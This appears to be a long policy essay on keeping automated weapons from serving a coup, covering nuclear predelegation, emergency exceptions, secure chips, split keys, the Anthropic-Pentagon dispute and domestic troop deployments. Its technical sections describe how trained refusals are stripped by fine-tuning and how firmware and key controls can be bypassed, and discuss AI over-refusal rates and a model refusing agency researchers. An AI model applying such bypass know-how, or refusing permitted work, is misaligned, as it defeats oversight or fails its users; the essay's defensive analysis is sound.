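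None of these reported provisions requires more than one person to agree to an attack. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals inside the United States. Arms Control Today finds the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in several rival proposals. Even so, a committee with a Republican majority accepted a limit on domestic use in the same document that encourages autonomous weapons abroad. This fits the idea that rules on force at home are easier to defend against the race argument.

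Congress had not passed a final law by early December 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, that the Senate failed to start debate on its committee's draft, and that staff from both chambers have been negotiating a compromise. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that party leaders were considering attaching the compromise to a government funding bill. If nothing passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Jack Reed, who is in line to lead the Senate committee, co-wrote the June bill that supplied most of the committee's language on autonomous weapons, so similar rules would probably return.

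## Emergency exceptions and orders delegated in advance

Any rule that requires several approvals fails if the approvers are dead, out of contact or too slow. The people who write such rules therefore add exceptions, and anyone who wants to use force without approval will look for them. An exception that one person can use alone reduces the number of people needed to one, however many approvals the normal rule requires. Most of the evidence on how exceptions work in practice comes from nuclear weapons, because governments had to plan for the death of the only person authorized to give the order.

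The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, even just after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without authorization. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that measures that help with one requirement often harm the other. A coded lock stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if the attack has killed everyone who holds the code. Giving a general the code solves that problem but also lets the general start a war. Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that elected civilians stay in control, which also conflicts with the other two.

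### Eisenhower's advance orders

Predelegation means giving subordinates permission in advance to use force in stated circumstances without asking again. President Dwight Eisenhower began predelegating the use of nuclear weapons in 1956, when he allowed air defense forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the commanders of the strategic bombers and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, according to *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government documents declassified.

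The commanders had most freedom where a mistake seemed least likely to start a general war. They could fire without asking at incoming bombers, or at a submarine about to launch missiles. If Soviet forces attacked the United States or American troops abroad, a commander first had to make "every effort" to reach the president without losing his own forces. If he failed and the United States itself was under attack, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory. A commander overseas could use nuclear weapons against the forces attacking him, but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union, as the National Security Archive explains. The Atlantic commander also had to follow a set procedure to confirm that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened, and to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum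 From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, which is still partly classified.

Eisenhower went over the drafts himself and tightened the wording so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The permission lasted only until a commander could reach the president or his successor. Eisenhower also objected to commanders passing the authority to their subordinates.

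Even with this care, the instructions left a lot to the commanders' judgment. They did not clearly exclude a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks had overwhelmed his troops. Commanders could also interpret their authority broadly. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The declassified instructions contain no permission for such a preemptive strike.

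A commander could also be wrong about the facts. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Suppose that in a given decade the chance of a real attack that cuts off the president is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a false alarm that looks like one is 1 in 100. Even if commanders correctly identify nine in ten false alarms, a mistaken launch is as likely as a justified one. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises with any exception for a very rare emergency that is easy to confuse with something more common.

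### How later presidents treated the orders

President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy still left the predelegation instructions in force through the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara called predelegation "not in the US interest", but in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson renew it, and Johnson did.

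The secrecy kept anyone outside a small circle from objecting. During the 1964 election campaign Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to correct the record, but he did not. Notes from a meeting that March show his advisers assuming that if commanders could not reach the president or a vice president, the power would pass to McNamara. By law it should have passed to the speaker of the House, because the country then had no vice president.

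According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), commanders in 1968 were still under orders to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries, or neither, was responsible. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change that October, and one told him, "This was dangerous." The new orders allowed a limited response against the country responsible and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. The old orders were nine years old, and secrecy had kept most people who might have noticed the problem earlier from seeing them.

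The public does not know whether or when predelegation ended. Feaver and Geers report a 1976 plan to withdraw at least part of it, but Bruce Blair's studies indicate that it continued until at least the late 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, unnamed sources said in 1998 that parts of it still existed.

Feaver and Geers make a fair case for predelegation. It costs almost nothing compared with communications that could survive a nuclear war, it gives the commanders' actions a legal basis, and the president can take back control if contact returns. But a commander with this authority must hold everything he needs to issue a valid order, so his subordinates could not tell an unauthorized order from an authorized one, and would open the locks and turn the paired keys for either.

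A president could reduce that risk by delegating launch authority to commanders jointly, so that no one of them could act alone. Up to seven commanders held advance authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Suppose each of seven commanders has a 1% chance of ordering a wrongful launch in a crisis and an 80% chance of surviving and being in contact. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of a wrongful launch is 6.8%. If two must agree, it falls to 0.2%, and the chance that at least two are available is still 99.96%. These figures assume that the commanders can talk to each other and that the same false alarm does not fool them all. Neither assumption is safe in a nuclear war. In a less extreme emergency, such as an enemy jamming a drone squadron's headquarters, requiring a second signature from a neighboring commander would add little burden.

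### Submarines, sealed letters and the Dead Hand

The problem was clearest on submarines, because a submerged boat may be unable to receive a code. For most of the Cold War, American missile submarines did not have permissive action links, the coded locks described earlier. Their crews needed a valid order to launch lawfully but could physically launch without anything from shore, so the main safeguard was that several people aboard had to cooperate.

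A British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions for a nuclear war. The letter stays locked in a safe, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. This "letter of last resort" is an order given in advance, but the commander may open it only if he concludes that the government at home is gone. Feaver and Geers see it as an answer to how much a government should publish about such orders. An enemy knows that the letters exist, which helps to deter an attack, but does not know their contents.

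The Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if a strike killed the leadership. Its sensors monitored Soviet territory for physical signs of a nuclear explosion. By the accounts of former Soviet officers, the leadership had to switch the system on in a crisis, and if contact with the high command then failed, a small crew in a bunker decided whether to retaliate. If so, Perimeter was less automatic than its nickname suggests, but it still moved the decision from the country's leaders to the crew on duty.

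### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of an officer stopping a nuclear launch comes from the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost contact with its superiors. In October 1962 the Soviet navy sent B-59 and three other diesel submarines toward Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships, whose crews did not know about the torpedoes, surrounded B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface.

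Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team aboard, gave the most famous account, in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were nearly flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting. Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach the General Staff and shouted that the war might already have started. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

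Another version puts the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) published this account from an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. American aircraft flew low over B-59 with searchlights and fired past it. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, which delayed Savitsky for a few moments. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

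Ketov was not aboard, and neither Orlov nor the two other crew members who later described the incident saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in a 1997 talk, his one public account, he said only that a captain in that position could have dived and used his weapons. He never mentioned his own part, and he resented the journalist who had revealed the story. The two versions may both be true. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, points out that the crew members' recollections don't clearly contradict each other, and Savitsky could have called for the torpedo twice.

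The number of officers who had to agree is even less certain. In the usual version, which National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) repeats, every captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board. The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* says the other boats needed only two officers. According to a press report posted by the National Security Archive, Svetlana Savranskaya, the historian who interviewed Ketov, said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. Peace News agrees but gives no source. Orlov mentioned only a consultation, and Arkhipov assumed that a captain in wartime was authorized to use his weapons. The Russian documents on the operation remain classified, so the three-officer rule may be real or a later guess that many writers have copied.

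B-59 is weak evidence for a formal veto and better evidence for having a second senior person who can see the situation for himself. Arkhipov could look at the American lights while Savitsky was climbing down a ladder, and he had enough rank for Savitsky to listen. He was aboard because brigade headquarters staff happened to travel on the boats. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once during the Cuban missile crisis. A designer should therefore expect people to exercise emergency authority when exhausted, cut off and frightened.

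### Three kinds of exception

Emergency exceptions differ in who decides whether the emergency is real. If a superior has delegated authority in advance, as Eisenhower did, the subordinate decides. He may misread events or stretch his instructions, and the remedy is to state the circumstances so narrowly that he has little to interpret.

If loss of contact triggers the exception, as with the British letters, nobody has to claim that anything has happened. Loss of contact is also easy to cause. An enemy can jam a radio, and a plotter inside the government can cut a cable or arrest the people who would have answered.

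If the leader can claim the emergency exception, the person who judges whether there is an emergency also gains power from it. This was true of President Yoon's martial law and of the clause in Germany's 1919 constitution that let the president rule by decree. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state a single head of state already decides on the use of nuclear weapons, so an exception is hardly needed there. The Romans reduced the danger by having a consul name somebody else as dictator. The modern equivalent would be to require certification of the emergency by an official whom the leader can't dismiss.

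A leader planning a coup could use all three. He could declare an emergency, cut off the people who have to approve attacks, and tell a loyal general that the conditions in the general's advance orders now apply. An exception for automated weapons therefore has to be safe even if the emergency is fake.

### Exceptions that survive an invented emergency

The army from earlier sections needs three approvals out of five to use its armed drones and air defenses. If its president wanted to occupy parliament, he could announce that foreign missiles were on their way and that there was no time to consult anyone.

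**Narrow targets.** The exception should cover only incoming weapons, never people. The president would then have working missile defenses, which are almost useless for occupying a building. Feaver and Geers similarly conclude that, for both nuclear and cyber weapons, the case for delegating in advance is much stronger for defense than for offense. Guns that shoot down small drones are harder to restrict because they can also shoot people, and software that makes them ignore people can be replaced. A steel stop that keeps the barrel from pointing lower than, say, ten degrees above the horizon would be harder to remove quickly. The gun would then be unable to hit drones that fly very low, and crews would have to deal with those under the ordinary rules.

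The approvers should agree in peacetime on a list of sites to defend, such as air bases, ports and power stations, and an emergency order should activate only the defenses at those sites. If the president could choose the area during an emergency, he could choose the capital and use the weapons against parliament. The location limit matters most for weapons that can move. An interceptor battery bolted to the ground at an air base stays there, so an exception that covers only fixed weapons doesn't need software to enforce the limit.

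**Automatic expiry.** Eisenhower's permission ended when a commander could reach the president, and nobody else could easily check how hard the commander had tried. A time limit is simpler. The weapons should switch off after a set period unless three of the five approve an extension, because a president acting alone could renew a six-hour permission indefinitely. Expiry alone is weak protection against a coup, however. A six-hour permission that began with Yoon's declaration would have expired only three minutes before martial law ended. A one-hour permission would have expired before his helicopters landed, but armed robots stored in the city could have reached the National Assembly's doors within that hour.

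The weapons should send a signed message to all five approvers, the courts and the leaders of the legislature as soon as someone uses the emergency exception, so that the person using it can't delay the news. Three objections should cancel the permission, because the normal rule requires three approvals, which is impossible once three of the five object. A president could get around this by cutting the lines or detaining the approvers before he starts. Running several separate cables to a fixed site makes the lines harder to cut. If no approver responds at all, missile defenses should keep running until the permission expires, since an enemy may have killed all the approvers. Deputies in other cities could then approve an extension. Any weapon that can attack people should stay locked if no approver responds.

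Within a few days after the exception is used, the approvers should decide whether the emergency was real, using evidence the president doesn't control, such as radar recordings. If three of them don't ratify what he did, he should lose the power to invoke the exception until a court restores it, and prosecutors should investigate. An honest mistake should carry no penalty, or a commander facing a real missile may hesitate. Ratification can't stop a coup that has already succeeded, because the new ruler will choose the ratifiers. But it can deter the subordinates he needs beforehand, because a general who is told to invoke the exception has to consider that the plot may fail and that somebody will then examine the radar recordings.

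Limits on targets and places matter most, because they restrict what someone can do by inventing an emergency, even if nobody objects in time. The others help mainly against smaller abuses, such as a commander using an urgent threat as an excuse to skip approvals he would probably have been refused.

These rules leave no emergency exception for automated attacks on people. If an enemy column crosses the border while jamming has cut off all five approvers, the drones stay on the ground. The army can make this less likely by naming deputies near the border and by approving a defensive area before the jamming starts, as it would for any attack under jamming. Soldiers could still return fire without anybody's digital signature. A small country facing a much stronger neighbor might reasonably accept more risk of misuse and let any two of several field commanders release drones within a few kilometers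 of the border. That strip should be far from parliament, so that the commanders can't use the drones against it.

### Notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This power is also an emergency exception, and until recently he did not have to tell Congress when he used it.

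That changed when the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long he expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces the current one.

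Notifying the committees is an improvement, because they include members of the opposition, whom the president did not appoint. The notice is still weak by the standards above. It can arrive up to 30 days late. The secretary must say how long the waiver is expected to last, but the section doesn't make it end then or let the committees cancel it, although Congress can always cut off the money. The waiver also concerns whether the Pentagon may develop or field a weapon, so the committees would learn nothing about particular attacks.

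No waiver or notice appears to have become public. The deputy secretary may not have used the power, or the notices may have stayed with the committees, since the section does not require anyone to publish them. A separate law requires a yearly report to the same committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Section 1061 added legal reviews to that report, so the committees can compare the weapons the Pentagon has fielded with the waivers it has reported.

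The Senate committee's draft for the following year's act would write the review process into statute. The notice duty applies to waivers under the directive "or any successor directive", so it might not cover a waiver of the statutory review. If the final law lets an official waive that review, Congress should extend the notice duty to the waiver in the same bill.

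## Whether the requirement survives those who hold the weights and the hardware

The approvals, time limits and location limits described so far work only while the machines' own software and electronics enforce them, and the army owns those machines and can take them apart. Unlike a thief, who has to break a captured drone's protections by himself, a head of state can order the engineers who built in a rule to remove it. How well a rule survives depends on whether it is in the AI model's training, the ordinary software around the model, the chips, or the keys and factories behind the chips. These locations differ mainly in how many people must help remove the rule and how long that takes.

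### Refusals trained into the model

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Developers can train a language model to refuse harmful requests, and they could try to train a weapon's model to refuse an order to attack a legislature. But the refusal is stored in the weights, and anyone who holds a copy can train the model further. People have repeatedly removed refusals this way, often cheaply and without much damage to the model's other abilities.

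*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive nine kinds of tampering in 21 small, openly available language models. It counted only results that kept at least 90% of a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering, including five that other researchers had hardened against it. According to an earlier review that the paper cites, the inventors of such defenses often reported resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers confirmed several hundred at best.

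These experiments tested chat models that refuse to answer questions, not weapons that refuse orders, and the defenses may improve. But a state would have far more computing power and time than these researchers had, and it could also discard a model that kept refusing and train another.

Developers can also leave out the dangerous ability. A missile-defense model that has never learned to recognize people cannot pick them as targets. An army could train it to recognize them, but that would take suitable images and engineers willing to do the work, so it is somewhat harder than removing a refusal.

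### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes a legal requirement that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The argument draws on the law on people who act for others, under which an employee who breaks the law for an employer remains responsible for it. This stops employers from profiting by having somebody else do the illegal part, and an agent that obeys every instruction would reopen that loophole. The military parallel is close, because a soldier must disobey an illegal order, but a robot that replaces him has no such duty unless somebody builds it in.

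The law is hard to write into a machine. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent, and that lawmakers did not write them for systems acting at superhuman speed and scale. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on what the commander knew and expected, and a drone may know much less than the commander did.

Armies also worry about mistaken refusals. Suppose a force gives its machines 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and the machines refuse 95% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones. The machines would then refuse nine or ten unlawful orders and about 200 lawful ones. Commanders would soon learn that a refusal is nearly always an error and demand a way to override refusals. An enemy could also provoke refusals by making its positions look like hospitals.

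Narrow rules would reduce these errors. Following a ban on entering the parliament building takes a map and hardly any legal judgment. The machine could also hold a suspicious order until three of the five approvers had signed it, so a mistaken refusal would only delay the mission.

A model that refuses orders is still more predictable than a reluctant colonel, because a plotter can test one copy in private and expect the others to behave in much the same way.

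### Software and chips around the model

The signature check in the drone squadron is ordinary software outside the model, so inspectors can read it line by line, which they cannot do with weights. It is also the easiest protection to remove, since one programmer's update can delete it from the whole fleet.

Signed firmware makes the requirement harder to remove. Firmware is the basic software that runs a device, and a secure chip can refuse to start the device unless the firmware carries the right digital signature. The factory permanently stores the matching public key in the chip. Phones and game consoles use such checks. The checks prevent a mutinous soldier with a laptop, or an enemy who breaks into the radio link, from installing altered software.

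Someone with physical access to a drone can replace its secure chip or its whole computer. Suppose this takes two hours per drone. Converting 5,000 drones would then take 50 technicians 25 working days, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. A job that one programmer could have done would now require many people, as a distributed veto needs. But five trusted technicians could convert 200 drones in ten days, which might be enough for some plotters. The designer should therefore build the secure chip into the parts that steer the drone and release its weapons, so that replacing the chip means rebuilding most of the machine.

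Remote attestation lets a device prove cryptographically to an outsider which software it is running. When the drone starts, its secure chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anything in the software changes. An inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops the army from replaying an old answer. The fingerprint can also cover the weights, so inspectors would detect a retrained model. Attestation shows only whether the model is the one inspectors tested, not how it behaves.

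Attestation detects changes but cannot prevent them. It is useful if the inspector works for a body, such as a court or legislature, that can act on a wrong answer or treat a missing answer as a warning. It covers only the machines that the inspector knows about. Rival states could in principle use it to check each other's approval rules, but each would worry about undeclared drones and about letting the other query its weapons.

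### Keys, factories and repair

Anyone who can sign the firmware can change any rule it enforces, so the chip should accept an update only if several bodies have signed it, as the approval rule requires for attacks. If too many of those bodies lose their keys, the army cannot fix a security flaw in the firmware.

Factories and repair depots can replace the chip that checks the signatures. A ruler who controlled a factory could have it make chips that accept only his key and carry identities that pass attestation. Governments can also compel companies to help. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned an AI company that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its model without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He did not do so, but a government could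 try the same with a chip maker.

When a country buys military technology from abroad, its ruler doesn't control the factory, but a foreign company or government gains leverage over its army. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven, battlefield software from the American company Palantir that helps identify targets. The defense minister said Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter relaying press reports, notes that keeping the servers in Poland doesn't determine who updates the software.

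### Permits that expire and off-switches

A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received a new permit signed by several parties. The security processor that Aarne and Petrie discuss for AI chips works on this principle. In a weapon, the chip would count hours of use and lock the firing circuit when the permit ran out.

A plotter would act just after a renewal, so he would have nearly the full length of the permit. A 30-day permit is nearly useless against a coup, which may be over in a night. A one-hour permit would be much better for armed robots in a capital. Permits for weapons at the border, where an enemy can jam the renewals, can be longer if the chip also blocks firing far from the border. Permits on the chips in data centers would do little to stop someone from removing a model's trained refusals, because that often takes little computing power.

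An off-switch works even if the plotter has just received a permit. Its safest form is probably a separate circuit between the computer and the weapon. When the circuit receives a valid signal, it cuts power to the trigger, whatever the model does.

An enemy could also send the signal at the start of an invasion, so the switch should need keys from three of the five holders. If the enemy has an independent 5% chance of stealing each key, his chance of switching off the fleet is about 0.1% under this rule, compared with 23% if any one key were enough. But if all five holders keep their keys in the same model of device, one flaw in that device may expose them all.

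A plotter could also misuse the switch by removing the circuit from his own drones and then disarming loyal units. Separate keys for each brigade would limit the damage from either kind of misuse, as would having each switch-off expire after two hours unless three holders extend it. The holders would need to be able to extend it under fire or during a coup.

### Several independent suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, because an executive at a sole supplier could secretly make every machine loyal to himself. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised like this. With one supplier, the whole force has a 5% chance of being compromised. With three suppliers of equal size, that chance falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises to 14%. A third might be enough for a coup if the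 rest stood aside, though the rest could still resist. The suppliers also need separate chips and separate models, or one fault could affect them all.

Having several suppliers is much less useful as a check on a head of state. If he needs only one of them, he can keep asking until one agrees, as he could with an override that any one holder can use. If each supplier would independently go along with an improper demand with probability 0.3, he has a 66% chance with three suppliers, against 30% with one. Requiring every weapon to have approval from all three suppliers' systems would lower his chance to 2.7%, but it would also let any one supplier disable the army.

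### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, tested whether a supplier can limit what a government does with its AI. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon demanded terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

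On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to end all business with it, including work unrelated to the military.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His strongest point was that elected leaders should decide how to fight, within the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael added that a hostile supplier might disable or alter the model during an operation. He also said that Anthropic had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A supplier that can be slow to answer is a serious problem in a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal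 Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to one that reserves control over lawful military uses of technology the armed forces depend on.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

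Anthropic had very little control over the model after delivery, though both sides spoke of a veto. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means to enforce them. Its real power was to refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

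### What the courts decided

On 27 August Judge Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had misused the statute, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and one wrote that the two sides were "very close".

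Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under another statute, which covers "any person" who may manipulate a system. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that designation two to one, holding that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not touch the model afterward. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and that the Pentagon feared deaths if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using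 the commercial version, and Anthropic had since resolved the problem. The dissenting judge thought this statute, too, required malice.

The fear of a refusal in combat is reasonable, and the Pentagon may choose another supplier for that reason. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether the same logic would make a logistics contractor a supply chain risk for refusing to send its staff into a war zone without protection. The ruling could also discourage suppliers from training weapons to refuse unlawful orders, because that training could constrain operations. No court has yet considered a refusal of that kind.

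On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had appeared by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while the California court's injunction blocks the wider measures.

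### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It orders a revision of Directive 3000.09 and tells national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report within 30 days to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

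The order's scope is debatable. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads it as ending contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text targets a company's ability to block or disable a system, which a clause like Anthropic's does not provide. Agencies will probably apply the broader reading anyway, because many people see the order as a response to the Anthropic dispute, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes.

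The ban on remote control by suppliers has a good reason: a company that could switch off an army would itself be a coup risk, and nobody elected its executives. The memorandum also calls for several vendors, so that no single one can hold up the armed forces, but this makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore.

The ban covers companies and adversaries but not courts or legislatures, so a law requiring a judge's signature before armed machines entered a city would not conflict with it. A trained refusal is harder to reconcile with the memorandum. The memorandum requires AI to operate in accordance with the law, which favors machines that refuse illegal orders. But it also requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that somebody can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives. A model whose refusals nobody could train away would seem to fail that test.

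### Who can defeat which layer

| Layer | Outsider | Subordinate | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Fail if he obtains the weights | Hold unless he can replace the model | Fail, probably within days or weeks |
| Ordinary software | Fails if he can install an update | Fails if he can install an update | Fails overnight |
| Signed firmware and secure chips | Hold against remote attack, less well on a captured machine | Hold unless he controls a key or a depot | Delay him by days or weeks |
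| Remote attestation | Reveals changes | Reveals changes | Reveals changes if an independent body does the checking |
| Keys split among several bodies | Hold unless he steals enough keys | Hold | Hold until he replaces the holders or the chips |

Technical protection, such as the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, works best against people without authority over the machines. Secure chips and split keys should give good protection against an outsider or a rebellious captain, at modest cost.

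No safeguard holds indefinitely against a head of state who controls the army, the factories and the people who hold the keys. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards but thinks they would still help, partly because some leaders consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. It counts technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that no one can remove alone. That claim is plausible while a company runs the model on its own servers and can refuse requests, but Anthropic's experience shows that it doesn't apply to a model the government runs itself.

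The best a designer can do against a president is to make removing the requirement slow, labor-intensive and visible to someone the president cannot dismiss. A three-week delay helps a lot if a court learns of the work on the first day and can order the technicians to stop. If nobody outside the chain of command is checking, the president can cancel out the delay by starting three weeks earlier.

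## Dividing command among branches and levels of government

A head of state can eventually have any built-in protection removed, so a country can also leave some of the money, the troops or the legal permission with institutions he does not command. The United States and Germany already do this with human soldiers.

### Money and militias in the United States

The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but only Congress can raise and fund armies, and it can fund them for at most two years at a time. The framers feared a standing army and wanted each new Congress to decide whether to keep paying for one. In theory, a Congress that distrusts the president can let the army's money run out by doing nothing.

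Presidents have found ways around Congress's control of army funding. When a budget dispute cut off military pay in October 2025, the Trump administration paid the troops with money meant for research. The two-year limit on army funding may also not cover weapons. In 1948 Attorney General Tom Clark advised that Congress could give the air force money for aircraft with no time limit. On that reading, Congress has to keep renewing soldiers' pay but could fund the purchase of robots just once. An automated army would still need money for fuel and repair crews, but Congress would have less control over it.

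The Constitution also divides force between the federal government and the states. Each state has a National Guard of mostly part-time soldiers, who answer to the governor until the president federalizes them, or calls them into federal service under his command. The District of Columbia's Guard always answers to the president. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using federal troops to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against rebellions and serious obstruction of the law.

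### Soldiers in American cities, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump federalized California's National Guard against the wishes of Governor Gavin Newsom. He relied on section 12406, a little-used statute that applies only to an invasion, a rebellion, or a situation in which the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws" (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). At the peak, about 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines were in the city (Fitzgerald, 2025, *Federal judge rules Trump's use of National Guard in L.A. was illegal*).

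California sued, and on 12 June Judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return control of the Guard to Newsom. The Ninth Circuit appeals court blocked the order the same day, as JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control* reports. A week later a panel of that court held that judges could review the president's decision but had to be "especially deferential", and the troops stayed. In September Breyer ruled that the troops had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up security perimeters and traffic blockades to help immigration officers.

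Another Ninth Circuit panel used the same deferential standard to side with Trump in the case over Portland, Oregon. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that the decision rested partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. Judges who defer to the president's account of the facts depend on his officials to report those facts honestly.

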